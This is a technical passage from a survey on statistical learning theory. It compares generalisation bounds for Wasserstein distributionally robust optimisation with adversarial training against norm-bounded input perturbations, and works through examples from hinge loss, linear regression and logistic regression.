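The bound holds because moving a sample at transport cost $s$ raises its loss by at most $\bar g(s)$, and by Jensen's inequality the average increase is at most $\bar g$ of the average cost. For a single sample at 0 with the loss $\sqrt{|z|}$ and $p=1$, the Lipschitz penalty is infinite because the loss has infinite slope at 0, while this bound is $\sqrt\rho$, the exact worst-case increase.

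The bound is also exact for the earlier classifier with all samples at distance 0.5 from the boundary. But $\Delta$ depends on the most vulnerable sample. For the classifier with 5% of its points at distance 0.05 and the rest at distance 10, the bound at $\rho=0.1$ is a 100% error rate, while the true worst case at order 1 is 6%. A companion lower bound, which averages over the samples, is just under 6%.

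The inequality concerns a given sample, so it doesn't bound the robust gap by itself. Chu derives a worst-case generalisation bound from it by taking a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$, which gives the same slow rate as the containment argument. A further result bounds the difference between the Rademacher complexities of the pointwise robust losses and the ordinary ones, and this bound doesn't depend on a network's depth or width. A crude bound of this type is easy to obtain. Since $f_\epsilon-f$ lies between 0 and $L\epsilon$, the complexities differ by at most $L\epsilon/2$. This crude bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so it helps only when attacks can barely change the loss.

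### The bounds side by side

| Result | Transport cost | Loss | Further assumptions | Rate in $n$ | Dependence on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Raginsky, Lipschitz class | $\|z'-z\|^p$, $p\ge1$ | Bounded, Lipschitz | Bounded data, finite entropy integral | $n^{-1/2}$ | One term proportional to $\rho^{-(p-1)}$ |
| Lee and Raginsky, one baseline loss | $\|z'-z\|^p$, $p\ge1$ | Bounded, jumps allowed | As above, plus the baseline | $n^{-1/2}$ | One term proportional to $1+(\text{diam}/\rho)^p$ |
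| Sinha and colleagues | Strongly convex, such as squared distance | Bounded; Lipschitz gradient for computation | $\lambda$ fixed in advance, finite entropy integral | $n^{-1/2}$ | None in the error term; computable only for small moves |
| An and Gao | $\|z'-z\|^p$, $1\le p\le\infty$ | Bounded, Lipschitz, piecewise smooth | Gradients bounded below for $p>1$, continuous $P$ | $n^{-1/2}$, down to a fixed residual | Part proportional to $\rho$; residual of order $\rho^2$ at order 2 for smooth losses |
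| Birrell and Shen | Hard or soft norm ball, labels fixed | Bounded, Lipschitz in the input | Bounded finite costs, finite entropy integral | $n^{-1/2}$ | None |
| *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* | $\|z'-z\|$ | Bounded, Lipschitz | Bounded data, one target distribution | $n^{-1/2}$, plus shift terms | Distance to the target falls, penalty rises |
| Chu | Any | Any | None | None: holds for the given sample | Concave function of $\rho^p$ |

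Le and Malick's inequality $R_n^{(B)}(f)\ge R^{(B-\alpha/\sqrt n)}(f)$ also applies at a fixed budget, but it bounds the risk against a slightly weaker adversary than the one used in training.

The size of the model class matters more than the radius in most of these bounds. Bounds that contain the entropy integral are as uninformative for large networks as the covering-number bound for ordinary training. An and Gao use Rademacher complexity, which can be far smaller than a parameter count suggests, but their bound requires an estimate for the network's gradient norms as well as for its losses.

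## The pointwise attack as a Wasserstein ball of infinite order

Two of the fixed-radius bounds already cover adversarial training, because they allow settings that express the pointwise attack as a worst case over distributions. An and Gao's theorem allows the order $p=\infty$, and Birrell and Shen's allows a hard norm ball.

### The distance and the equivalence

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved. As $p$ grows, the longest moves dominate the average, and in the limit only the longest one counts:

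$$W_\infty(Q,Q')=\inf_\pi\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\|z-z'\|.$$

The essential supremum is the furthest that the plan $\pi$ moves any mass, ignoring moves with zero probability. In the first section's example, the mass at 0, 1 and 2 has to end up at 1, 2 and 3. Shifting everything by 1 gives a longest move of 1, while carrying a third of the mass from 0 to 3 gives a longest move of 3, so $W_\infty=1$. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that some plan always attains the infimum, so $W_\infty(Q,P)\le\epsilon$ exactly when one can turn $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass further than $\epsilon$. Since the attacker can't change labels, a move between two labels counts as infinitely long.

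The pointwise robust risk is the worst case over this ball:

$$R(f_\epsilon)=\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_Q[f].$$

To prove that the right-hand side is no larger, let $Q$ be any distribution in the ball and take a plan that moves no mass further than $\epsilon$. If the plan moves mass from $z$ to $z'$, the attacker can also reach $z'$ from $z$, so $f(z')\le f_\epsilon(z)$. Averaging over the plan gives $\mathbb E_Q[f]\le R(f_\epsilon)$. For the other direction, fix $\eta>0$ and choose for every $z$ a point $m(z)$ within reach where the loss is at least $f_\epsilon(z)-\eta$. Moving the mass at each $z$ to $m(z)$ gives a distribution in the ball with average loss at least $R(f_\epsilon)-\eta$, and $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small. The same argument works for $P_n$.

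Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, stated this equality and also stated that, for finite orders, the pointwise robust risk is at most the distributionally robust risk at the same radius.

The duality formula gives a second proof. Under Birrell and Shen's hard constraint, the transport cost is 0 for a move of at most $\epsilon$ that keeps the label and infinite for any other move, so every finite budget $B$ allows the same distributions. The inner supremum is then $f_\epsilon$ for every $\lambda>0$, and the dual objective $\lambda B+\mathbb E_P[f_\epsilon]$ falls to $R(f_\epsilon)$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

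### Conditions on the loss

The equality holds for a finite sample without further conditions, but for the population it also requires $f_\epsilon$ to have a well-defined average. This can fail because $f_\epsilon$ is a supremum over uncountably many points. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, construct a classifier in three dimensions whose error region is a Borel set (the usual kind of measurable set), although the set of inputs within $\epsilon$ of that region is not. They start from a Borel set in the plane whose projection onto a line is not Borel, and bend the plane onto half of a cylinder of radius $\epsilon$. A point on the cylinder's axis is then within $\epsilon$ of the bent set exactly when it belongs to the projection.

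The proof also has to choose the points $m(z)$ measurably. Staib and Jegelka's short proof assumes that a maximiser exists and does not discuss measurability. Pydi and Jog show that, for non-negative losses, the equality holds whenever $f$ is Borel measurable in the input, provided that $P$ is extended in the standard way to a larger family of sets. The proof also covers a slightly larger class, the upper semianalytic functions. A further version for all Lebesgue-measurable losses on $\mathbb R^d$ needs care, since a distribution without a density need not assign a probability to every Lebesgue-measurable set. If the loss is upper semicontinuous on $\mathbb R^d$, a worst-case distribution also exists, and the attacker can produce it by moving each input to a single new position, so randomising the attack or splitting mass gains nothing against a fixed classifier.

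Neural networks with continuous activations and a continuous loss meet all these conditions. So does the 0–1 loss if inputs on the decision boundary count as errors.

### Inside or outside the loss

Linear classifiers with the hinge loss show how replacing the shared budget with separate ones changes the training objective. Let $m_i=y_i\,w^\top x_i$ be the margin of sample $i$. An attacker who moves $x_i$ by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, and can achieve this amount. Adversarial training therefore minimises

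$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\,1-m_i+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

while Wasserstein DRO of order 1 on an unbounded feature space minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-m_i)+\rho\|w\|_*.$$

The penalty is inside the loss in the first objective and outside it in the second. Take three samples with margins 2, 1.05 and 0.5, a dual weight norm of 1, and a radius and attack budget of 0.1:

| Margin | Loss without attack | Loss under the pointwise attack | Loss under the order-1 worst case |
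|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.217 | 0.267 |

The order-1 adversary uses its whole budget to move the third sample by 0.3. The pointwise attacker can't concentrate its budget on one sample, and it wastes the first sample's share because the loss there stays at zero. In general the two averages agree when $\rho=\epsilon$ and no margin exceeds 1.

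Whether the penalty is inside or outside the hinge loss affects the size of the weights. Suppose every sample lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, at a distance of 0.5. Every margin is then $0.5s$, where $s=\|w\|_*$. The order-1 objective is $\max(0,1-0.5s)+0.1s$, which has its minimum of 0.2 at $s=2$. The adversarial objective is $\max(0,1-0.4s)$, which is zero for every $s\ge2.5$. Adversarial training thus puts no upper limit on the weights once the data are safely separated, although larger weights make the loss steeper.

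The penalty's position also affects generalisation. The order-1 penalty cancels in the robust gap, but a penalty inside the loss need not. With $\|w\|_*=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, suppose 10% of the training points and 30% of the population have margins below 1, and all other margins are above 1.1. The attack then adds 0.01 to the empirical risk and 0.03 to the population risk, which widens the gap by 0.02.

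The 0–1 loss shows a similar difference. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, consider the nearest correctly classified sample, at distance $\eta$ from the error region. If $\rho\le\eta/n$, the order-1 adversary can move at most that one sample into the error region, and the worst-case error is the training error plus $\rho/\eta$. For a small enough radius, Wasserstein DRO therefore selects the classifier with the largest margin among those with the fewest training errors. A pointwise attack of budget $\epsilon$, however, doesn't distinguish between two classifiers with the same training errors if both have margins above $\epsilon$.

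### Linear regression at every order from 2 to infinity

In linear regression, one formula covers both problems. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study the squared loss with an adversary who can change the inputs but not the responses. Let $r_i=y_i-\theta^\top x_i$ be the residuals. For $2\le p<\infty$ they prove that

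$$R_n^\rho(f_\theta)=\sup\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2\;:\;t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nt_i^p\le\rho^p\Big\}.$$

Each sample has its own attack budget $t_i$, and the adversary chooses how to distribute the total. The formula is exact, without the small error from splitting a sample that appeared in the general case. For $p=2$ the supremum is $\big(\sqrt{R_n(f_\theta)}+\rho\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$, the formula behind the square-root lasso. For $p=\infty$ the constraint becomes $t_i\le\rho$ for every $i$, and the supremum is the objective of adversarial training,

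$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\rho\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

When the squares are multiplied out, the two objectives differ only in the middle term, which is $2\rho\|\theta\|_*$ times the root-mean-square residual at order 2 and times the mean absolute residual at infinite order. For residuals 0, 0 and 3 and $\rho\|\theta\|_*=0.1$, the mean squared error is 3 without an attack, 3.36 at order 2 and 3.21 at infinite order. If all residuals have the same size, the two objectives are equal. The difference between one shared budget and separate budgets depends on how much the sizes of the residuals vary across samples.

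Stefansson and colleagues also extend error bounds for the square-root lasso and for adversarial regression to all the orders in between. They assume a true linear model $y_i=\theta_*^\top x_i+e_i$ and measure the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true predictions at the training inputs. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let $q$ satisfy $1/p+1/q=1$. If the radius exceeds

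$$\frac{2\,\|X^\top e\|}{n^{1/p}\,\|e\|_q},$$

the error is at most

$$6\rho\,\|\theta_*\|_*\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|e_i|^q\Big)^{1/q}+2\rho^2\|\theta_*\|_*^2.$$

For normal errors and bounded inputs, a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is large enough, and the error then shrinks at the same rate. Under the maximum norm, the error shrinks like $1/n$ if few coefficients are nonzero and the inputs satisfy a condition limiting their correlation. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the required radius, so users can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. These results treat the attack budget as a regularisation parameter that shrinks as data accumulate. They do not bound the error under an attack of fixed size on new inputs.

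### How quickly finite orders approach the attack

At order $p$, the adversary can move one sample by $n^{1/p}\rho$ if it leaves the others in place. With 50,000 samples, at order 2 that distance is 224 times the radius $\rho$. It is 4.7 times the radius at order 7 and still 1.11 times at order 100.

Staib and Jegelka tested the transition on MNIST by training networks at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7. Their algorithm keeps a separate budget for each image, starting at 0.1, and redistributes the budgets within each batch. As the order rose, the learned budgets clustered more closely around 0.1, and test error under attack approached that of adversarial training with a one-step attack.

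In a separate comparison by Staib and Jegelka at order 2, adversarial training with an iterative attack had the lowest test error under iterative attacks, ahead of both versions of their distributional method. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that making the model robust to the stronger adversary may have raised its pointwise loss. The earlier comparison of threshold classifiers shows that the second explanation is possible even with exact optimisation.

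### A jump in the optimal risk

Suppose there are two classes and no restriction on the model class. Pydi and Jog show that the lowest pointwise robust risk any classifier can achieve then equals the largest error an attacker can force by moving first, choosing a distribution for each class from the $W_\infty$ ball around that class's original distribution. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) credits them with the first theorem of this kind.

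*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which the optimal risk jumps. Three equally common classes sit at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ in the plane. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates, and $\epsilon=1$. All three points are at distance exactly 1 from the origin, so the attacker can move every input there. No classifier can then be right more than a third of the time, and one that always names the same class achieves this, so the optimal risk is 2/3.

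If the third class moves outward to $(-1-\eta,0)$, for any $\eta>0$, its distance to each of the other classes becomes $2+\eta$, so no point is within distance 1 of both the third class and another class. The attacker can still merge the first two classes, which forces a risk of at least 1/3. A classifier attains this risk by predicting the third class within distance 1 of its new position and the first class everywhere else. The optimal risk therefore drops from 2/3 to 1/3, although the data distribution moves by only $\eta$ in $W_\infty$ and $\eta/3$ in $W_1$.

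Two classes are enough. If two equally common classes on a line are exactly $2\epsilon$ apart, the optimal risk is 1/2, and at any greater distance it is 0.

Kim and Kwon show that the optimal risk is upper semicontinuous, so it can jump in only one direction. When distributions converge to $P$, the limit of their optimal risks can be lower than the optimal risk for $P$ but not higher. The optimal risk for data that closely resemble $P$ can therefore greatly underestimate the optimal risk for $P$, while any overestimate vanishes in the limit.

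A continuous transport cost removes the jump. If we replace the pointwise attack in the three-class example with a Wasserstein ball of order 2 and radius 1, the adversary can still move all three classes to the origin before the shift, and the optimal risk is again 2/3. After the third class shifts outward by 0.01, moving all three classes to the origin slightly exceeds the budget, but the adversary can leave 2% of the third class in place and still force a risk of 0.66.

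Kim and Kwon prove a general result for a version of the problem that subtracts the transport cost from the risk instead of limiting it. With the zero-or-infinite cost, this version has the same optimal risk as the pointwise attack. They replace that cost with a regular one, such as $(\|x'-x\|/\epsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. The adversary's gain at a data point is then

$$\phi(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\Big[\ell(h(x'),y)-\Big(\frac{\|x'-x\|}{\epsilon}\Big)^p\Big].$$

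Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, the adversary never makes a move that costs more than 1, so it never moves an input further than $\epsilon$. Within that distance the cost has slope at most $p/\epsilon$, so a small change in $x$ changes the cost of every worthwhile move only slightly. Therefore $\phi$ has Lipschitz constant at most $p/\epsilon$ in $x$ for every classifier, even one whose predictions jump. If the distance between data points counts a difference in labels as 1, replacing $P$ with $P'$ changes the average of $\phi$ by at most $\max(1,p/\epsilon)\,W_1(P,P')$. The bound holds for all classifiers at once, so it also holds for the optimal risk. Kim and Kwon's error rates are based on this bound, which weakens as $p$ grows and the cost approaches the zero-or-infinite one.

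A Lipschitz loss can also give continuity. If every loss in the class has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ in the input on $\mathbb R^d$, then so does every pointwise robust loss $f_\epsilon$, because the attacker can make the same move from two neighbouring inputs. If class proportions are fixed and transport is allowed only within classes, the optimal pointwise robust risk over these losses changes by at most $L$ times the order-1 distance between the data distributions. The jump in Kim and Kwon's example requires classifiers whose output can change abruptly.

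## Whether the Wasserstein guarantees carry over to adversarial training

A pointwise attack corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of infinite order. Most theorems about Wasserstein DRO assume a finite order, and many need a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, whereas an attack budget $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Six arguments might extend these theorems to adversarial training despite the differences. Some of their steps come from papers, and the steps marked "derived here" are short derivations from published results.

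### Replacing the attack by a larger ball

The infinite-order ball around $P$ lies inside the order-$p$ ball of the same radius, so, as Staib and Jegelka noted,

$$R(f_\epsilon)\le R^\epsilon(f)\qquad\text{for every }p\ge1.$$

Any upper bound on the distributionally robust risk is then also an upper bound on the pointwise robust risk.

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, build their bounds for support vector machines, neural networks and principal component analysis on this inclusion. The distribution of the attacked inputs depends on the model, so they replace it with the worst distribution in the ball. They work at order 1, which gives the largest ball and so the loosest bound. Their metric also assigns a finite distance between different labels, so the order-1 adversary can change labels, which the pointwise attacker can't do.

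Their condition on the loss is weaker than a common Lipschitz constant. From each data point, the loss may rise at most in proportion to the distance moved, with a constant that can depend on the point and the model. Let $\lambda_n^+$ be the smallest constant that works at every training point. At that price per unit of transport no sample gains by moving, so the dual formula gives

$$R_n^\epsilon(f)\le R_n(f)+\lambda_n^+\,\epsilon.$$

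The resulting bound on $R(f_\epsilon)$ contains both terms on the right, plus a statistical error from a covering argument. Tu and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of the two data-dependent terms. At $\epsilon=0$ their bound reduces to an ordinary risk bound, unlike Lee and Raginsky's.

The term $\lambda_n^+\epsilon$ does not vanish as $n$ grows, and for a given model it never decreases, because it depends on the steepest rise in loss from any sample. For the earlier threshold classifier, if every sample is 0.5 from the boundary and $\epsilon=0.1$, then $\lambda_n^+=2$ and the term is 20 percentage points, although no attack of size $\epsilon$ succeeds. If even one of 50,000 samples is 0.01 from the boundary, $\lambda_n^+$ is 100 and the term is 10, although the loss can't exceed 1.

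Using the order-$p$ training risk directly is less wasteful, but it leaves a similar difficulty. The robust gap of adversarial training satisfies

$$R(f_\epsilon)-R_n(f_\epsilon)\;\le\;\big[R^\epsilon(f)-R_n^\epsilon(f)\big]+\big[R_n^\epsilon(f)-R_n(f_\epsilon)\big].$$

The fixed-radius theorems show that the difference $R^\epsilon(f)-R_n^\epsilon(f)$ is small for large $n$. But $R_n^\epsilon(f)-R_n(f_\epsilon)$ compares two adversaries on the same training data, and this difference does not shrink with more data. For the threshold classifier, it is 20 points at order 1 and 4 points at order 2 for every sample size. So the inclusion certifies a model's adversarial risk if somebody computes its order-$p$ worst-case risk, as Wasserstein DRO does, but not if they only know that its adversarial training loss is low.

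The certificate can even be exact (derived here). Le and Malick proved that $R_n^{(B)}(f)\ge R^{(B-\alpha/\sqrt n)}(f)$ for budgets $B$ that are small compared with the critical radius. Setting $B=\epsilon^p+\alpha/\sqrt n$ gives

$$R_n^{(B)}(f)\;\ge\;R^{(\epsilon^p)}(f)\;\ge\;R(f_\epsilon)\qquad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F.$$

Setting the Wasserstein DRO radius slightly above the attack budget therefore gives an upper bound on the risk under attack. The constant $\alpha$ is the one that led to the requirement of more than $10^{11}$ samples for logistic regression.

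### Containment at infinite order

The containment argument has a direct counterpart for pointwise attacks (derived here). Suppose $W_\infty(P,P_n)\le r$. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within $\epsilon$ of $P$ lies within $\epsilon+r$ of $P_n$, so

$$R(f_\epsilon)\le R_n(f_{\epsilon+r})\qquad\text{for every loss }f.$$

A model that withstands a slightly stronger attack on its training data would then withstand the original attack on new data, however many parameters it has. Li and Li's classifier, which is correct only within $\epsilon$ of the training points, does not violate this inequality, because its training error rises sharply once the attack budget exceeds $\epsilon$.

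How small $r$ can be is the subject of García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*. They consider data in a bounded, connected, open region with a Lipschitz boundary, with a density that stays between two positive constants. With a probability that approaches 1 polynomially in $n$,

$$W_\infty(P,P_n)\le C\begin{cases}(\log n)^{3/4}\,n^{-1/2}&\text{if }d=2,\\[2pt](\log n/n)^{1/d}&\text{if }d\ge3,\end{cases}$$

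and no better rate is possible. For finite orders the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is large enough. The additional logarithm appears because the infinite-order distance depends on the emptiest part of the space instead of the average. If one cuts a cube into about $2n/\log n$ equal cells, a given cell stays empty with a probability of roughly $n^{-1/2}$, so some cells almost certainly do. Mass at the centre of an empty cell has to travel at least half the cell's width.

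The region must be connected because any surplus of samples in one part has to move to the others. Suppose 51% of the mass lies in the left half of an interval of length 1 and 49% in the right half, each spread evenly. Shifting mass to the right by at most 0.01 evens out the two halves, since each bit of mass only has to move slightly towards its neighbour. If a gap separates the halves, the surplus 1% has to cross it. For a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, $W_\infty(P,P_n)$ is therefore 1 unless the sample splits exactly in half. In their proof, García Trillos and Slepčev cut general regions into pieces and take special care to pass such surpluses between neighbouring pieces.

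When labels are fixed, as in the containment argument for finite orders, mass cannot move between classes, so the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is infinite unless their class proportions match. With two equally common classes, only 0.36% of samples of 50,000 examples match the population proportions exactly.

Treating each class separately solves this problem (derived here). Let $\pi_y$ and $\hat\pi_y$ be the population and sample shares of class $y$. Suppose that, for every class, the infinite-order distance between its population distribution and its samples is at most $r$. For a loss between 0 and $M$, applying the triangle inequality within each class and then correcting the proportions gives

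$$R(f_\epsilon)\le R_n(f_{\epsilon+r})+\frac M2\sum_y|\hat\pi_y-\pi_y|.$$

For two balanced classes and 50,000 samples, the correction is below $0.0044\,M$ in 95% of samples, so the labels add little to the bound once one conditions on the class. García Trillos and Slepčev's conditions must then hold within each class, and they still fail for a class made of two separate clusters. One can treat clusters, or small cells of the input space, like additional labels. With $m$ cells in total, the average correction is at most $\tfrac M2\sqrt{m/n}$ and $r$ is the diameter of the largest cell, so this approach requires no assumption about the density.

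The main obstacle is dimension. With a million samples in three dimensions, $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.024, which could be small compared with a realistic attack. In the earlier example of images with independent uniform pixels, $r$ is at least 0.49, which makes the bound practically useless. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) advise against simply training with a larger attack budget for similar reasons: the infinite-order ball takes no account of labels, and the radii it needs are typically too large.

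### Letting the order grow

Since the order-$p$ constraint turns into the pointwise one as $p\to\infty$, one could also apply a finite-order theorem at a very large order. How large it must be follows from Markov's inequality (derived here). In an order-$p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, at most a share $(1+\eta)^{-p}$ of the mass can move further than $(1+\eta)\epsilon$. For a loss between 0 and $M$ this gives

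$$R(f_\epsilon)\;\le\;R^\epsilon(f)\;\le\;R\big(f_{(1+\eta)\epsilon}\big)+M(1+\eta)^{-p},$$

and the same holds on the sample. With $\eta=0.1$, the last term is $0.39\,M$ at order 10 and $0.0085\,M$ at order 50. If $g_p(n)$ bounds the robust gap at order $p$, then

$$R(f_\epsilon)\le R_n\big(f_{(1+\eta)\epsilon}\big)+M(1+\eta)^{-p}+g_p(n).$$

So a finite-order theorem implies a statement about pointwise attacks, provided the attack on the training data is a little stronger. The value of this statement depends on how $g_p(n)$ grows with $p$. Lee and Raginsky's bound contains the factor $(\text{diam}/\epsilon)^p$, which is $10^{50}$ at order 50 if the diameter of the data space is ten times the budget. In Birrell and Shen's bound, order $p$ has the same effect as $p$ additional parameters, so its contribution grows only like $\sqrt{p/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Fifty extra parameters are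 negligible for a network with ten million, but the bound also contains the covering number of the whole class, which has a significant effect.

Setting $p=\infty$ from the start does not work for the exact certificates. The zero-or-infinite cost of a pointwise attack violates both of Le and Malick's conditions on the transport cost, because it is discontinuous and is zero between some distinct points. Their proof also fails, because it divides the sampling error by the dual variable $\lambda$. With this cost, the transformed loss does not depend on $\lambda$, so the dual objective is smallest as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Increasing the budget $B$ wouldn't compensate for sampling error either, because every finite $B$ allows the same attacks.

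Only an increase in $\epsilon$ makes the attacker stronger, and for some models that is enough. In the earlier logistic regression example, the data lie within distance 1 of the origin and the weight vector has length 1. The direct argument given there shifted every sample by the same distance, which is a pointwise attack. Repeating it for the attacked loss (derived here) shows that, with 95% probability,

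$$R(f_\epsilon)\le R_n\big(f_{\epsilon+23/\sqrt n}\big)$$

for the whole class and any fixed Euclidean budget $\epsilon$. With 50,000 samples, training against a budget larger by 0.10 therefore gives an exact upper bound on the risk under attack. As before, the argument does not extend to deep networks, whose loss can be flat around many training points.

### Covering the attacked losses

Counting functions in the sup-norm leads to a bound on the robust gap of adversarial training itself. Suppose two losses $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $t$ at every point. At the input where the attacker does most damage to $f$, the loss $g$ is at most $t$ lower, so $g_\epsilon\ge f_\epsilon-t$. Exchanging $f$ and $g$ gives

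$$\|f_\epsilon-g_\epsilon\|_\infty\le\|f-g\|_\infty.$$

Birrell and Shen use this inequality in the proof of their covering lemma. Any collection of functions that approximates $\mathcal F$ to accuracy $t$ thus yields one of the same size for the pointwise robust losses. The elementary covering bound from the first section then applies to them unchanged. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

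$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|R(f_\epsilon)-R_n(f_\epsilon)|\;\le\;2t+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N(t)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the class has $k$ parameters and $N(t)\le(C/t)^k$, choosing $t=1/n$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a logarithm. A guarantee therefore exists for bounded, continuous losses that depend smoothly on finitely many parameters. Their robust gap goes to zero at a fixed attack budget, with no change to the training objective. The argument works with fixed labels and with constant losses in the class, both of which cause problems for the exact certificates. It requires nearby parameters to give nearby losses at every input the attacker can reach, but the loss need not be Lipschitz in the input.

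The table evaluates the bound for $C=10$ and $\delta=5\%$.

| Parameters | Bound on the robust gap with 50,000 samples | Samples needed for a bound of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 points | 5,700 |
| 3,072 | 63 points | 2.6 million |
| 10 million | 3,600 points | 13 billion |

The bound for the large network is again uninformative, and even a linear classifier with one weight per pixel has a bound above 60 points.

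The attack budget does not appear in the bound, which is the same for ordinary training, so the bound can't explain why a network should have a much larger generalisation gap under attack than without one. Sharper bounds for ordinary training measure the distance between two losses on the sample, or on average over the data, instead of everywhere. This refinement does not transfer to attacks, because two losses can be close in this sense and still differ greatly under attack (derived here). Let $f$ be zero everywhere, and let $g$ equal 1 in a tiny region within $\epsilon$ of each training point and zero elsewhere, including at the training points themselves. The two losses agree at every training point and nearly everywhere else, yet $f_\epsilon=0$ and $g_\epsilon=1$ at every training point. For some classes of classifiers under the 0–1 loss, the ordinary gap therefore shrinks uniformly as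 the sample grows, but the robust gap does not.

### A second, shrinking ball

The shrinking-radius theorems were designed to correct for sampling error in a given loss, and nothing prevents that loss from being $f_\epsilon$. The trained model then minimises

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb E_Q[f_\epsilon],$$

where the attack budget $\epsilon$ is fixed and the statistical radius $\rho_n$ shrinks. If a certificate holds for the class of pointwise robust losses, this quantity is an upper bound on $R(f_\epsilon)$.

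Whether a certificate holds depends on which properties of the losses the attack preserves (derived here). If every $f$ in the class is bounded, continuous and $L$-Lipschitz on a convex input space, so is every $f_\epsilon$. If the original class is compact with a finite entropy integral, then by the covering inequality so is the class of attacked losses. Le and Malick's theorem therefore applies with a continuous transport cost for the outer ball, as long as the critical radius of the attacked losses is positive. That radius is smaller than for the original losses, because a point now only has to come within $\epsilon$ of a maximum of $f$. Even if $f$ is differentiable, $f_\epsilon$ can have a kink where the worst input jumps from one place to another, so Azizian and colleagues' theorem for smooth losses does not generally apply.

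The two balls can be merged into one adversary (also derived here). On a convex input space with fixed labels,

$$\sup_{x'}\big[f_\epsilon(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big]=\sup_{x''}\big[f(x'',y)-\lambda\max(0,\|x''-x\|-\epsilon)^p\big].$$

On the right, the adversary is penalised only for the distance it moves beyond $\epsilon$. This is the soft norm ball that Birrell and Shen study, with a transport budget that shrinks as $n$ grows. Letting the training adversary move slightly outside the attack ball is therefore a way to account for sampling error.

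For Lipschitz losses, the outer ball of order 1 adds at most $\rho_nL$ to the training loss. The certificate therefore also implies $R(f_\epsilon)\le R_n(f_\epsilon)+\rho_nL$, so a Wasserstein theorem does bound the robust gap of plain adversarial training. But for a general class, the radius is either of order $n^{-1/d}$ or contains Le and Malick's $\alpha$, which grows with the number of parameters. The covering bound is simpler and has better constants.

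Selvi and colleagues carried out the two-ball approach for logistic regression, where both worst cases are computable. As with the hinge loss, the attack goes inside the loss as a penalty on the weights. With $\|\cdot\|_{a*}$ for the dual of the attack norm, the attacked loss is

$$\ell_\epsilon(x,y)=\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_{a*})\big),$$

which is convex in the weights and, as a function of the margin, has slope at most 1. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of changing a label and $\|\cdot\|_*$ the dual of the norm that measures transport of the inputs. Training with an outer ball of order 1 and radius $\rho$ then means minimising

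$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big\{\ell_\epsilon(x_i,y_i),\ \ell_\epsilon(x_i,-y_i)-\lambda\kappa\big\}$$

over $w$ and $\lambda\ge\|w\|_*$. At such a price the outer adversary gains nothing by moving inputs, so its only remaining choice is whether to flip each label at a cost of $\lambda\kappa$. The problem is convex, and standard solvers handle it in polynomial time for the usual norms. If labels can't change, it reduces to adversarial training plus the penalty $\rho\|w\|_*$, which puts one penalty inside the loss and another outside.

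If $\rho$ is of order $(\log(1/\delta)/n)^{1/d}$, the ball contains the true distribution $P$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the optimal value is then an upper bound on the trained model's risk under attack. To make this bound less conservative, Selvi and colleagues use a second data set, for instance synthetic data, drawn from a distribution $\hat P$. They draw a ball around this data set too, with a radius equal to the distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ plus an allowance for sampling error, and take the worst case only over distributions in both balls. The intersection still contains P with high probability, so the upper bound still holds.

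Computing the worst case over the intersection is NP-hard, even with one training point and one auxiliary point. With a single ball, the adversary does best by leaving each input where it is. With two balls, an input has to stay close to a training point and an auxiliary point at once, and the best position may lie anywhere between them. Selvi and colleagues therefore solve a convex problem whose value is an upper bound on the true worst case. The problem has a block of constraints for every pair of training and auxiliary points, and its solution can ignore the auxiliary data if they don't help. The method requires an estimate of the distance between $P$ and $\hat P$, which is rarely known. More auxiliary data can't push the second radius below that distance, so Selvi and colleagues call the method asymptotically inconsistent. The inconsistency arises only when the auxiliary sample grows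 alone, because if the original sample grows too, the first ball shrinks to $P$ and so does the intersection.

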